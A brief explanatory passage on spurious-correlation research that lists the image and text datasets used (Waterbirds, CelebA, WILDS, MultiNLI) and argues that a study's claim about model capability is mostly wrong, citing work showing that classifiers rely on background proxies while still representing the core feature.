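Waterbirds, CelebA and six of the ten WILDS datasets consist of images. But researchers also used text from the start. The 2019 paper on group DRO used MultiNLI, and WILDS later included comments, reviews and computer code.

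The claim about capability is mostly wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a network can represent the bird well and still rely on the background, so it fails to use a capability it has. Hermann and colleagues measured which of two available features a network prefers, which is close to the study's question. The study itself notes in its appendix that the core feature often remains decodable when a classifier relies on the proxy.
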